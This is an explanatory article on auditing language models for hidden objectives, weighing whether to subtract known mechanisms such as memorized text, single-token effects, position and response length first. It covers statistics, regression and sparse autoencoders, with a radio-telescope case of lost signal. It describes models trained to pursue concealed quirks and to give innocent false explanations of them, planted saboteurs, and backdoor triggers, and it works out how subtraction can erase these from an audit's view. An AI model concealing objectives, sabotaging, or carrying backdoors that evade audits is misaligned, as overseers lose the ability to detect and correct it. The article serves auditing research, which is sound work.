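# Explaining Away Known Mechanisms Before Searching for Hidden Objectives

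## What it means to explain away a known mechanism

Explaining away known mechanisms is a strategy for auditing AI models. It is used when an auditor suspects that a model has a hidden objective, meaning a goal that shapes its behavior but that it does not disclose when asked. The auditor first explains as much of the behavior as possible by ordinary mechanisms, such as reactions to single words or memorized passages, and then looks for the objective in the behavior that remains unexplained. No single paper introduced the strategy. Versions of it appear in statistics, in research on the internal workings of models and in investigations of suspicious behavior, and in all of them the first step can discard what the auditor is looking for.

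Suppose a language model adds chocolate to recipes, even when a user asks for French onion soup. It may have learned to associate the word "recipe" with chocolate, perhaps because most recipes in its training data were desserts. It may be reproducing one strange page it memorized. Or it may be adding chocolate to serve a goal. The recipe alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct.

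Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a model toward about fifty such quirks, including adding chocolate to recipes "even when this is completely inappropriate". They then trained it to conceal the reason. When they had the finished model continue a text about an assistant with the chocolate habit, it wrote that the assistant had perhaps come to associate chocolate with good reactions from users. This innocent explanation is very weak evidence, because the researchers had generated the concealment examples with an instruction to pretend that the quirks were benign. An auditor has to confirm an ordinary cause with evidence other than the model's own explanation.

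### Some vocabulary

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each one. A single number rarely means much on its own, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to reconstruct the activations from a few active units at a time. They call each unit a feature and describe it by the texts that activate it. The reconstruction is never exact, and the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the share of the variation in the activations that it misses, with 0 as a perfect score. The residual is what remains after subtracting a prediction from the real values.

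An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired objectives or behaviors. A real audit comes without an answer key, so researchers practice on planted objectives, which they train into a model on purpose. For Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, that meant 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors that it does not admit to when asked. An automated investigator that could only chat with these models, and had ten guesses per attempt, named the right behavior about 35% of the time. Harmless models belong in such exercises too. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report an audit that caught three planted saboteurs and left two benign models unflagged. Without the benign pair, a method that flagged everything would have looked just as good. (Those saboteurs had no training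 in concealment, which makes them an easier target than a hidden objective.)

### Two causes of one effect

The phrase "explaining away" comes from research on reasoning under uncertainty. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, a 1993 paper put online in 2013, credit it to Max Henrion's work of 1986 and Judea Pearl's of 1988. In their example, whether a farmer used a good fertilizer in early spring is unrelated to the weather later on. But once somebody learns that the crop was extremely good, news of wonderful weather makes it less likely that the fertilizer was good. Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, define the pattern as one in which confirming one cause of an event "reduces the need to invoke alternative causes". They connect it to Occam's razor and to diagnosis, where it helps the diagnostician shorten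 the list of candidates. An auditor who starts with the ordinary mechanisms hopes to narrow the possible explanations in the same way.

The numbers are easy to work through. Let H be a hidden objective with probability 0.01 and K a known mechanism, say a memorized recipe, with probability 0.3. Assume for now that H and K are independent, that either one produces the chocolate every time, and that nothing else does. The behavior B then appears unless both causes are absent:

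P(B) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.70 = 0.307

P(H given B) = 0.01 / 0.307 ≈ 0.033

Seeing chocolate in the soup raises the probability of a hidden objective from 1% to about 3.3%, and that of a memorized recipe from 30% to about 98%. The auditor then finds the recipe in the training data and shows that it is enough to produce the chocolate. Since the recipe guarantees the chocolate, the chocolate is no longer evidence about a hidden objective, and the probability of one returns to 1%.

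Confirming K does not reduce the probability of H to zero. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, make the same point in general form: confirming a fully sufficient cause returns its rivals to the probability they had before anyone observed the effect. An auditor who writes "memorization, therefore no hidden objective" has overclaimed, because the model is still as suspect as it was before the chocolate appeared. If K produces the chocolate only half of the time, the model remains more suspect than it was at the start. The behavior then raises the probability of H to 6.3%, and confirming K lowers it to 2%, which is still twice the starting value.

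Ruling out K has the opposite effect and raises the probability of H. In the idealized example, H becomes certain because no other cause remains, but real lists of causes are never complete. If some unlisted cause produces the chocolate 5% of the time, ruling out K raises the probability of H from 1% to about 17%. This increase is why the strategy can be useful, but its size depends on how often unlisted causes produce the chocolate, which the auditor has to guess.

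Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Suppose that K is present in 90% of the cases where H is present, while its overall probability stays at 0.3. Both are then present with probability 0.009, and at least one of them with probability 0.301. Seeing the behavior still takes H to about 3.3%. But confirming K now gives

P(H given B and K) = 0.009 / 0.3 = 0.03

and the auditor's work has moved the suspicion from 3.3% to 3%. A link this strong isn't far-fetched, because an objective needs means. A model with the goal of pleasing a grader has to have picked up somewhere what the grader likes. In the chocolate model the means were in fact memorized text, since the researchers had taught it the quirks through synthetic documents. Finding those documents would have been a correct discovery and almost no evidence against an objective that worked through them.

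If K is sufficient for the behavior, then after K is confirmed, the probability of H is its prior times the ratio of P(K given H) to P(K). This ratio measures how much more common the mechanism is among models with the objective than among models at large. It is 1 in the independent case and 3 in the linked one. For real models it is a guess, and an auditor who reports that a behavior "has an ordinary explanation" has usually made that guess without stating it.

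Confirming one cause can even raise the probability of another. Cruz and colleagues imagine two kinds of mosquito that rarely bite but nearly always bite together, so a bite from one is evidence of a bite from the other. This can also happen with independent causes, depending on a property that Wellman and Henrion identified and called product synergy. It compares two products. The first is the probability of the effect with both causes present times its probability with neither. The second is its probability with only the first cause times its probability with only the second. If the first product is smaller, confirming one cause makes the other less likely; if it is larger, confirming one makes the other more likely.

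With a backdoor, a trained behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input, confirming the trigger makes a hidden objective more likely. Let K be the presence of an odd word in the prompt, and let the behavior be certain when both the word and the objective are present and 10% likely otherwise. The products are 0.1 and 0.01. With the same starting probabilities as before, the probability of H is 3.6% after seeing the behavior and 9.2% after also confirming that the word was there. An auditor who stopped investigating after concluding that the model "reacts to a word" would miss this evidence for a hidden objective.

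Evidence for one cause can make another less likely or more likely, depending on a third cause that the auditor has not listed or checked. Druzdzel and Henrion construct a case with three causes in which evidence for the first makes the second less likely when the third is known to be present, and also when it is known to be absent. But when nobody knows whether the third is present and the odds are even, evidence for the first makes the second more likely.

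Cruz and colleagues note from earlier experiments that people tend to explain away by less than the rule requires. An auditor who does this errs toward suspicion, but where causes are linked, the smaller adjustment may be more accurate than the textbook calculation.

### What an auditor can subtract

The calculation above concerns a hypothesis about cause. The auditor lists ordinary causes, tests them and rules some out, without changing any measurement. Much of the work with similar names instead removes part of a number, or part of a long list of numbers.

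A reward model grades responses during the training of another model, and its grades depend partly on things nobody meant to reward. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) cites length and format as known examples, and reports that a leading open reward model often gives higher grades to responses with redundant spacing. To find out what else affects the grades, a researcher can use regression to estimate the part that length predicts, then study the rest.

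The auditor can do the same with activations by subtracting whatever a simpler predictor reconstructs, such as the identity of the current token or the activations of other models on the same text, and searching the residual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use other models to find out whether an oddity is generic, shared across a family of models, or specific to the model under audit. A residual of this kind contains more than unknown structure. For SAEs, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the residual mixes structure that the dictionary of features is badly suited to express with errors in fitting the dictionary.

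The difference matters most when H and K are linked. Confirming K should then change little about how likely H is, and a careful auditor who is weighing hypotheses can allow for that. An auditor who subtracts K from the activations removes everything that overlaps with K, including part of the objective if the objective works through K. The auditor gets no warning of this signal loss, because a residual that has lost the objective can look just like the residual of a model with no hidden objective.

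### For and against subtracting first

The reason to subtract known mechanisms first is that common patterns can obscure rare ones. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify inputs by two properties, one easy to compute and one hard. It got both right on new examples, and both outputs were of the same kind. Yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the network's last internal layer, and the hard one for only about 5%. This was partly because the network learned the easy property first, and teaching it the hard one first narrowed the gap. Properties that are merely more frequent in the data get a similar advantage. SAEs inherit this bias because training them to minimize squared error favors whatever varies most, as *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position,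 and more* (2024) had already warned. An objective that appears in one conversation in a thousand is at a disadvantage in all these respects.

In large models, a single component can account for nearly all of the crowding. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a known effect in which a few abnormally large values put most of the variance along one direction, as much as 99.9% of it in Qwen-2.5-7B. Their SAEs for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If one direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reproduces it almost exactly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total, or roughly 890 times here.

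Delisle and Tan then removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards. When they retrained from a different random start, 73–99.5% of the 50 most important features reappeared in the affected models, up from 4–39.5%. The error on the remaining variance fell by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, the most lopsided case, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. The result is good evidence that a dominant component makes the rest harder to see. It doesn't show whether a hidden objective would have been in the rest, because none of these models had a planted objective.

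Audits give some indirect support for this. When Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave their investigator the most active SAE features at each token, it did little better than with chat alone. They attribute such failures partly to the investigator's inability to tell signal from noise. Most of that noise may well have ordinary causes. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that single tokens were enough to activate 76% of the features in an SAE for one layer of GPT-2, a small model.

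The argument against subtracting frequent patterns is that the hidden objective may be one of them. Flattery and self-promotion, two of the AuditBench behaviors, appear in so many ordinary answers that the investigator reliably found them just by chatting. If frequent patterns were subtracted, these behaviors would be among the first removed.

The chocolate model is a more worrying case. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues examined it with an SAE that other researchers had trained on the original model, which had no quirks. One of the SAE's features fired where the altered model recommended films for no reason, wrote numbers with needless decimal places or urged users to vote. In the original model, the same feature had responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. The altered model therefore represented its new objective at least partly with an existing feature.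 An auditor who subtracted everything the original model's SAE could reconstruct would have subtracted this trace too. It is uncertain how much this would have hurt the audit. The researchers knew what they were looking for when they picked the feature out of the twenty most active, and they say they don't know whether it would have led an auditing team to the objective.

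## Removing a known effect by regression, and the signal lost with it

Nobody knows how much of the chocolate model's objective a subtraction would have removed. For linear regression, the loss can be calculated with a few lines of algebra. The procedure, called residualization, fits the known components and keeps only the residual for further analysis.

An auditor is studying a reward model that gives higher grades to longer responses. The auditor records the length and grade of each response in a set and fits the straight line that predicts grade from length with the smallest total squared error. Each response's residual is its actual grade minus the predicted one. A residual of +2 means the response received two points more than the line predicts for its length. The residuals are uncorrelated with length, so the auditor can read the responses with the highest residuals to look for something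 else the model rewards.

### The cost of overlap

Suppose that the reward model also has an undisclosed preference for flattery, and that flattering responses tend to be long. Let y be the grade, k the known property (length), h the hidden one (flattery) and e noise that is unrelated to either:

y = a·k + b·h + e

Scale k and h so that each has a mean of zero and a variance of one, and let r be the correlation between them. The line that best predicts y from k alone has the slope

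Cov(y, k) / Var(k) = a + b·r

The true effect of length is only a. The extra b·r appears because long responses are also flattering ones, and a regression on length alone cannot separate the two. Subtracting the prediction leaves

y − (a + b·r)·k = b·(h − r·k) + e

The variance of h − r·k is 1 − 2r² + r², or 1 − r². Flattery contributed b² to the variance of the grades, and only a fraction 1 − r² of that remains in the residual. This fraction is 91% at a correlation of 0.3, 75% at 0.5, 36% at 0.8 and 19% at 0.9. Collecting more responses doesn't raise this fraction, because it depends only on r. The same algebra applies if y is one of the model's activations instead of a grade.

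The part of the signal that remains is also distorted. The residual contains the term −b·r·k, so a long response with an average amount of flattery gets a negative residual. At r = 0.8, such a response has an expected residual of −1.6b if it is two standard deviations longer than average. The responses with the lowest residuals therefore include long ones with average flattery as well as short ones with very little, and an auditor who reads them may not recognize what they have in common.

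This happens because the auditor estimated the effect of length from responses in which flattery varied along with length. If the auditor could lengthen responses without making them more flattering, for instance by padding them with neutral sentences, the change in grade would reveal the true value of a. Subtracting a·k would then leave b·h + e, with the effect of flattery intact. But this requires an experiment on the model, not just a fixed set of graded responses.

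### Why the theorem's remedy is out of reach

Regression has a standard remedy for overlap, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. Econometricians named it after a 1933 paper by Frisch and Waugh and a 1963 paper by Lovell, though *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) traces the result back to Yule in 1907. The theorem concerns the coefficient of one variable in a regression that also includes others. To get the same coefficient in steps, an analyst first regresses that variable on the others and keeps the residual, then does the same with the outcome, and finally regresses the second residual on the first. With only k and h in the model, the steps are:

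h̃ = h − r·k

ỹ = y − (a + b·r)·k

Cov(ỹ, h̃) / Var(h̃) = b·(1 − r²) / (1 − r²) = b

The overlap cancels and the analyst recovers the true b. This follows from linear algebra and requires no assumptions about how the data arose. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) adds that residualizing the variable of interest is crucial, but residualizing the outcome is optional. Since h̃ is uncorrelated with k, regressing the raw grades on h̃ also gives b.

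The auditor in the example has regressed only y on k, which is the optional step. Regressing ỹ on the raw h gives b·(1 − r²), so at r = 0.8 flattery appears to have 36% of its real effect. Correcting this requires regressing h on k, which takes a flattery score for every response. An auditor who doesn't yet know to look for flattery doesn't have those scores.

Searching through a fixed list of candidates is easier, because the auditor can residualize each one. Geneticists often have such a list. *Genome-Wide Detection of Allele Specific Copy Number Variation Associated with Insulin Resistance* describes a two-stage search. The researchers adjusted the trait for non-genetic factors, screened the genome against the residuals, and then re-analyzed the 1,000 most promising locations with a full model. Screening on residuals is conservative compared with the full model, and they acknowledge that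 they could have missed interesting markers, but they accepted this to save computation. An auditor can use the same procedure for any suspicion specific enough to score, but a hidden objective that nobody has thought of won't reach the second stage.

Overlap makes the full regression's estimate of b less precise but does not bias it. The standard error of b grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), so at r = 0.8 the auditor needs about 2.8 times as many responses to estimate b as precisely as with no overlap.

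### The cost of irrelevant regressors

Known components rarely consist of a single variable, so a cautious auditor might add format, topic and a few hundred word counts to the regression. But each added regressor removes some of the hidden signal, even when the two are unrelated.

With n observations, a signal is a list of n numbers, or a direction in a space of n dimensions. The predictions that p regressors can produce fill only a p-dimensional part of that space, and subtracting the fit removes whatever portion of the signal lies in that part. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) writes the operation with the matrix

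H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

where X has one row per observation and one column per regressor. The fitted values are Hy and the residuals are y − Hy. The diagonal entries of H add up to p, provided that no regressor duplicates a combination of the others. For a signal of independent random values with variance s², the expected sum of squares that the fit removes is s² times this diagonal sum, or p·s², out of a total of n·s². The average loss is therefore p/n. Fitting 300 irrelevant regressors on 1,000 observations removes 30% of the signal's variance, and fitting 1,000 of them removes everything.

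This loss shrinks as the data grow. On 100,000 observations, the same 300 regressors remove 0.3% of the variance. An auditor can also avoid the loss by estimating the coefficients on one half of the data and subtracting their predictions from the other half, though errors in the coefficients then add some noise. Neither method reduces the loss caused by overlap between the hidden signal and the known effects. If the hidden signal has a correlation of 0.8 with a real known component, removing that component leaves 36% of the signal's variance. Adding 300 irrelevant regressors on 1,000 observations leaves 70% of that, or about 25% of the original variance.

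Working in two steps also makes the result look more certain than it is. Software that receives only the residuals computes standard errors without accounting for the degrees of freedom used by the first regression. Under the correction in *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, the correct standard error is about 20% larger than the reported one when 300 regressors are removed from 1,000 observations. Ordinary least squares fails when the number of controls is large relative to the sample, and *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) recommends regularized versions, which penalize large coefficients.

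### Warnings from other fields

*On the misuse of residuals in ecology* (2001) found that 8% of the papers published in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* in 1999, and 2% of those in *Ecology*, compared groups by analyzing the residuals of an earlier regression. Freckleton (2002), in a paper of the same title, objected that this gives biased estimates whenever the explanatory variables are correlated, as they generally are in ecological data. The bias is the factor 1 − r² from the flattery example. Freckleton recommended multiple regression instead, which puts all the variables into one model and "achieves what residual regression claims to do". This is good advice for an ecologist who has measured every variable, but an auditor can follow it only after finding a candidate for h.

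When two explanatory variables were correlated, some psychologists of language regressed one on the other and used the residual in its place, hoping to separate the two effects. Wurm and Fisicaro (2014), in *What residualizing predictors in regression analyses does*, tried this on an older dataset in which ten people read seven sentences. Reading time rose with the number of words in a sentence and with the number of new arguments (the participants that a verb relates to each other). The two counts had a correlation of 0.696. Each predicted reading time when used alone, but when both were in the model, only the number of words had a statistically significant effect.

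Wurm and Fisicaro then replaced the number of words with its residual after regression on the number of new arguments. The coefficient and standard error for words did not change. The coefficient for new arguments returned to 1.512 seconds, its value as the only predictor, and its standard error fell from 0.424 to 0.305, which made the effect look highly significant. Residualizing words had given new arguments all the variance that the two counts shared. When they residualized new arguments instead, the shared variance went to words. Both versions explained the same proportion of the variation in reading times, so the fit gave no reason to prefer either.

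An auditor who subtracts the effect of length before looking for anything else makes the same kind of choice, and attributes to length all the variance it shares with flattery. The data neither support nor contradict this attribution. It may be a sensible convention when the known mechanism is much more probable than the hidden one, but then the auditor has assumed that the known mechanism explains the overlap and can't report that as a finding.

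Epidemiologists have studied what happens when the known variable is a step through which the hidden cause acts. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes and heart disease, which in turn raise the risk of death. A study that controls for diabetes and heart disease leaves out some of the main ways obesity kills, and so underestimates its danger. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* reports that earlier reviewers judged 34 of 97 studies to be "possibly over-adjusted" in this way.

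Regression removes the entire signal of an objective that works only through the known mechanism. Suppose a model's objective is to please its grader, and it does so only by writing longer answers. Then b is zero, the objective affects the grade by a·r, and subtracting the effect of length leaves only e. This is true whether r is 0.8 or 0.1, so a weak correlation between the known mechanism and the objective does not prevent the loss.

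Adjustment can also create a false signal. *Not always towards the null* lists four kinds of variable that can increase bias when researchers adjust for them. These include the intermediate step, as with diabetes, and the collider, which is a common effect of two causes. Adjusting for a collider can make unrelated causes look related. For example, once a farmer knows the size of the crop, news about the weather should change what the farmer believes about the fertilizer.

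### How the PAPER telescope lost its signal

In 2015 a team of radio astronomers published a result, but their analysis had removed nearly all of the signal they were looking for. They had tested for this kind of loss and found almost none.

Their telescope was PAPER, the Donald C. Backer Precision Array for Probing the Epoch of Reionization, a field of antennas in the Karoo desert of South Africa. It was built to detect radio waves from the hydrogen that filled the universe before the first stars and galaxies ionized it, within about a billion years of the Big Bang. Hydrogen emits these waves at a wavelength of 21 cm, and the expansion of the universe has stretched them to about two meters. Our galaxy and others emit at the same wavelengths, and this foreground is 10,000 to 100,000 times brighter than the hydrogen signal.

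In *PAPER-64 Constraints on Reionization*, Ali, Parsons and colleagues (2015) used 64 antennas in a 135-day campaign. They did not detect the hydrogen, but they lowered the upper limit on the power of its fluctuations from (41 mK)² to (22.4 mK)², where mK is thousandths of a degree and the square converts temperature to power. They attributed some excess power to the foreground and to interference between antennas. They reasoned that because foreground can only add power, any that remained would make the limit more cautious. This holds only if the analysis did not also remove hydrogen signal.

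The team weighted the data to suppress the foreground. Each measurement consisted of 20 numbers, one per frequency channel. Foreground emission varies smoothly with frequency, so it makes the channels rise and fall together, while the hydrogen signal should not. A covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of channels varies together. Multiplying the data by the inverse of this matrix suppresses the patterns with the most variance, and a final normalization restores the scale of the signal. If the true covariance matrix is used, the method loses no signal on average.

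The team did not know the true matrix and estimated it from the same data that they were about to weight. They had also averaged the data over about half an hour at a time to reduce noise, which left roughly 20 independent samples for a matrix of 20 by 20. In the terms of the regression example, p was about as large as n. Chance fluctuations in the hydrogen signal therefore entered the estimated matrix as if they were patterns of contamination, and the weights suppressed them along with the foreground. (Weighting is a different operation from regression, so p/n does not give the exact loss.)

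Cheng, Parsons and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Signal Loss in the 21 cm Reionization Power Spectrum*, reproduced the effect with simulated data. They added random noise, representing hydrogen, to a smooth wave representing the foreground. With 100 time samples and 20 channels, the weights removed the wave and left the hydrogen signal slightly too weak. The loss was much larger after they averaged the samples in groups of four, leaving 25. But when they suppressed only the strongest pattern, which was the wave, and weighted everything else equally, they recovered the hydrogen signal with negligible loss.

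### Why the first injection test missed the loss

An injection test adds a known signal before the subtraction and measures how much of it survives. Ali and colleagues ran one with 40 simulated skies at each of several signal strengths and concluded that the weighting removed less than 2% of the signal at the strengths that mattered.

Let x be the real data and e the injected signal. The analysis computes weights R from the sum x + e and applies them to that sum. If Q is the matrix that picks out fluctuations of a given size, the output before normalization is

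(x + e)ᵀRQR(x + e) = xᵀRQRx + eᵀRQRe + 2·xᵀRQRe

The team compared only the middle term, eᵀRQRe, with the power they had injected. They left out the last term because x and e were independent, so they expected products of the two to average to zero. That would have been correct with fixed weights, but R depended on both x and e. In a small sample, x and e overlap by chance, the overlap enters the covariance matrix, and inverting the matrix reverses the overlap's sign. The weighted data then contain a negative trace of the injected signal. When the injected signal was about as strong as the data, the last term was negative and nearly as large as the middle one, so the two almost canceled.

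Cheng and colleagues repeated the test using the total output. They injected signals at 50 strengths, 20 times each, and worked out which strengths were compatible with the output from the real data. An output of 10⁵ in their units could come from a signal as strong as about 10⁹, so the weighting had removed around 99.99% of the signal. Injecting the signal before the time-averaging filter, rather than after it as in the original test, raised the estimated loss further.

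Two other errors had kept the problem hidden. The team had computed its error bars by resampling about 700 time points as if they were independent, which made the bars too small by a factor of about two in mK. It had also underestimated the telescope's noise by a factor of about three. The error bars therefore seemed to agree with the expected noise. With a correct noise prediction, the team would have seen that the result was too good. A check on a final result is weak evidence if the check itself contains an error in the same direction.

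### The revised limits

In a 2018 erratum, Ali and colleagues retracted the limit. Kolopanis, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *A simplified, lossless re-analysis of PAPER-64*, then reanalyzed the data with separately written software, equal weights and no foreground filter. Their limit near the original redshift was (200 mK)², about 80 times higher in power than the retracted one. They still used a milder time filter. It removed 7.97% of the power in a simulated sky, so they multiplied their results by 1.086 to compensate.

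The original limit had already been used to argue against many scenarios in which hydrogen in the early universe was very cold. According to *PAPER-64 Constraints On Reionization II* (2015), fluctuations in such cold hydrogen would generally have exceeded some 100 to 1,000 mK². The original limit of about 500 mK² fell within that range and so seemed to exclude many of these scenarios, but the revised limit of 40,000 mK² is too high to exclude any. Kolopanis and colleagues advise readers to disregard the temperature constraints, though the method behind them can still be used with better data.

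The original weighting had reduced the signal by a factor of 10,000, but the limit rose by much less than that because the new analysis dropped the weighting instead of correcting for it. Cheng and colleagues had found that, after accounting for the lost signal, the original weighting gave a worse limit than equal weights did. Suppressing only the strongest patterns, about three of them, gave the best result, though it was only slightly better than equal weights. Suppressing more patterns made the uncorrected result look better and the corrected one worse. An auditor who judges a subtraction by how little it leaves behind would likewise overlook the signal it removed.

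Less subtraction left more contamination. To investigate it, Kolopanis and colleagues divided the observations into two stretches of sky and took the difference between their power, which did not require fitting and subtracting the foreground. The hydrogen signal should be about equally strong in both stretches and cancel, while the foreground differs between them. Much of the unexplained power remained in the difference, which is evidence that it did not come from hydrogen.

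Cheng and colleagues also suggest estimating the weights from similar but separate data, such as other pairs of antennas or times when the foreground is stronger. The weights could then suppress the contamination shared by both datasets without fitting chance fluctuations in the one under study. This is the split-sample remedy from regression, and it has the same limitation, since it would still remove a signal that resembles the foreground in both datasets.

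An injection test can miss that kind of loss too. Cheng and colleagues point out that their test assumes they know the strength and structure of the real signal. In the flattery example, an auditor could add a random signal to 1,000 grades, regress them on length, and recover about 99.9% of the signal. But if flattery has a correlation of 0.8 with length, the same regression removes 64% of the variance due to flattery. To detect this loss, the auditor would have to inject a signal with the same correlation to length as the real one, and that correlation is unknown. The auditor can instead inject signals with a range of correlations and report how much of each remains after the regression, so that if the search finds nothing, readers know what it could have found.

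## Removing what single words and positions predict

Before an audit begins, the auditor knows which word or piece of a word each token is and how far into the text it comes. Both strongly affect a model's activations. The auditor computes the average activation for each word or each position and subtracts it, which is what regression does when the known component is a category. For a quantity like length, the auditor would fit a line instead.

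### A lookup table for words

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Thomas Dooms and Daniel Wilhelm examined a public SAE for GPT-2 and estimated that 35–45% of its features mainly rebuild common single tokens and almost 70% mainly rebuild common pairs. Many more features respond to single tokens, which is a looser condition. They went through the first 21 features by hand and judged more than half uninteresting in this sense. One responded to the words "recipe" and "recipes". An auditor investigating why a model adds chocolate to recipes would find a feature like that active every time, whatever the reason for the chocolate.

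They attribute this to the training text. In a large collection of web pages, many short sequences of tokens are over a million times more common than an arbitrary sequence. Getting the common ones right therefore helps most in training, and the error was lower for more common tokens. Activations also tend to resemble their tokens. In every model and layer they checked, more than 20% of the activations at the end of a prompt matched the prompt's last token, shown alone, better than any other token. This was true even for Gemma 2B, whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens.

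Their remedy is a lookup table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The encoder, the half of the SAE that turns an activation into features, stays as it was:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here a is the activation at token t, the W and b terms are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The reconstruction gains one term at the end:

â = W_dec f + b_dec + W_lookup(t)

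Each entry starts from the activation that the model computes when the token follows only the start-of-text marker. Starting at half of that value worked well. Training then settled on an estimated 0.4 to 0.6 times the value, depending on the model and the layer, so the features presumably still rebuilt part of each word.

The table changes what the features are trained to rebuild, but the encoder still receives the whole activation, including whatever the word contributes. A feature can therefore still respond to a single word, though training rewards this less. In the SAEs with a table, fewer than 5% of the features fired on any single token shown alone.

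On layer 8 of GPT-2, these SAEs reconstructed the activations as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Dooms and Wilhelm also tried a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, and measured how much its prediction error rose when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. Using the table reduced this increase from 7.6% to 4.5% at layer 12, from 8.1% to 5.5% at layer 16 and from 15.5% to 12.1% at layer 20. They trained the Pythia SAEs on too little text for the figures to be final, though the ordinary SAEs showed no sign of catching up.

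The evidence that the remaining features are more interesting is weaker. The two researchers blindly scored 20 features from each of five SAEs from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The table raised the average score from 1.7 to 3.0 in one design and from 1.1 to 2.9 in another. But the public SAE, which has no table, scored 2.5, so the advantage over the best ordinary SAE was at most half a point. With 20 features per SAE, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

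Features for single words aren't always clutter, either. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared two SAEs of Gemma-2-2B on 474 tokens that had a matching feature in both. For 93% of code and math tokens, the SAEs agreed to within two on the number of layers in which the feature was necessary. They agreed for only 29% of function words such as "the". A lookup table is most useful for very common words, and those are the words for which a feature can look essential in one SAE and redundant in another.

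### How the table could absorb a trigger

Suppose a model has a backdoor with a one-word trigger. Wherever the word appears, the activation shifts by an amount v along some direction, and this shift causes the backdoor behavior. The table has one vector for that word. If the features contribute nothing, the vector with the smallest squared error is the average activation at the word. When the shift occurs every time the word appears, the average contains all of v. The reconstruction is then correct without any feature for the trigger, so an auditor who reads only the features misses it.

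If only a share q of the word's occurrences carry the shift, the table absorbs q·v. The residual is (1 − q)·v where the shift is present and −q·v where it is absent. The average squared size of the shift was q·v² before the subtraction, and afterwards it is

q·(1 − q)²·v² + (1 − q)·q²·v² = q·(1 − q)·v²

so a fraction 1 − q survives. A trigger that works every time leaves no trace. One that works in a tenth of the word's occurrences, perhaps because it also requires the user to ask about money, keeps 90%.

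This is an inference from the equations, not an experimental result. Dooms and Wilhelm used ordinary models with no planted trigger. Their method also trains the table and the features together, so some of the shift could still end up in a feature. But a trigger word's entry can contain part of the shift even if the word never occurs in the SAE's training text, because the entry's starting values come from the model under audit. A simple test would be to plant triggers with several values of q, train an SAE with a table on each model, and see which triggers still have a feature. The result would also matter for anomaly detectors, since some tests of them use a single cue, a name in the prompt.

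The table subtracts only at the trigger word. Later tokens have other entries, so any shift that carries over to them can still show up. *LLM Forensics* (2026) traced a backdoor that makes a model switch languages and found that its circuit passes through a bottleneck at the last token of the trigger. Switching off selected SAE features there suppressed the foreign-language output, and switching on features associated with the trigger made clean prompts produce the target language, mainly French. For a one-word trigger, this bottleneck would be exactly where the table subtracts. A single-token table would remove less of the shift from a trigger of several tokens, because the trigger's last token usually also occurs in ordinary text, which makes q small. Dooms and Wilhelm propose extending the table to longer sequences, which would remove more clutter but also more of the shift from longer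 triggers.

The auditor can recover some of what was lost by reading the table, which still stores the subtracted part as one vector per token. An entry far from those of words with similar meanings would be worth examining.

### Separating position from context

Position needs a different treatment, because the same position occurs in every text. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each activation into four parts:

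h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

A context c is one sequence of text, and t is a position in it. The global mean μ is the average over all contexts and positions. The position term is the average at position t across all contexts, minus μ, and the context term is the average over all positions in context c, minus μ. The residual is what remains after subtracting the other three terms. This decomposition is a two-way analysis of variance.

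With a single number in place of each activation, two contexts and two positions are enough to show how the method works.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Context B | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Average | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The global mean is 6. The position terms are −2 and 2, and the context terms are −3 for A and 3 for B. For the first position in A, the prediction is 6 − 2 − 3 = 1 and the actual value is 2, so the residual is 1. The other predictions are 5, 7 and 11, which leave residuals of −1, −1 and 1. These residuals arise because activation rises more from the first position to the second in context B than in context A, a difference that neither average captures.

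How much subtracting position helps depends on the model. Song and Zhong measured the size of the positional part relative to the activations after removing the global mean. On the same web text, the ratio averaged over layers was 0.84 for GPT-2 but only 0.14 for Llama 2. The positional part lay close to a subspace of about a dozen dimensions or fewer. It was almost perpendicular to the context part in GPT-2, but less so in Llama 2. The angle matters if an auditor deletes the positional directions instead of subtracting one average per position, because deletion also removes anything else the model represents along them.

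Subtracting position alone removes little of a rare objective's effect. If an objective acts only on the first token of an answer, and only in one context out of a thousand, 99.9% of its effect survives, by the same calculation as for the trigger word. In very small samples, the subtraction can spread an effect across the table. Adding 4 to the last cell of the example, which makes it 16, changes all four residuals by 1, so the size of the changes doesn't show which cell was altered. With 128 positions and the 6,400 contexts that Song and Zhong sampled, over 99% of such an effect stays in its own cell.

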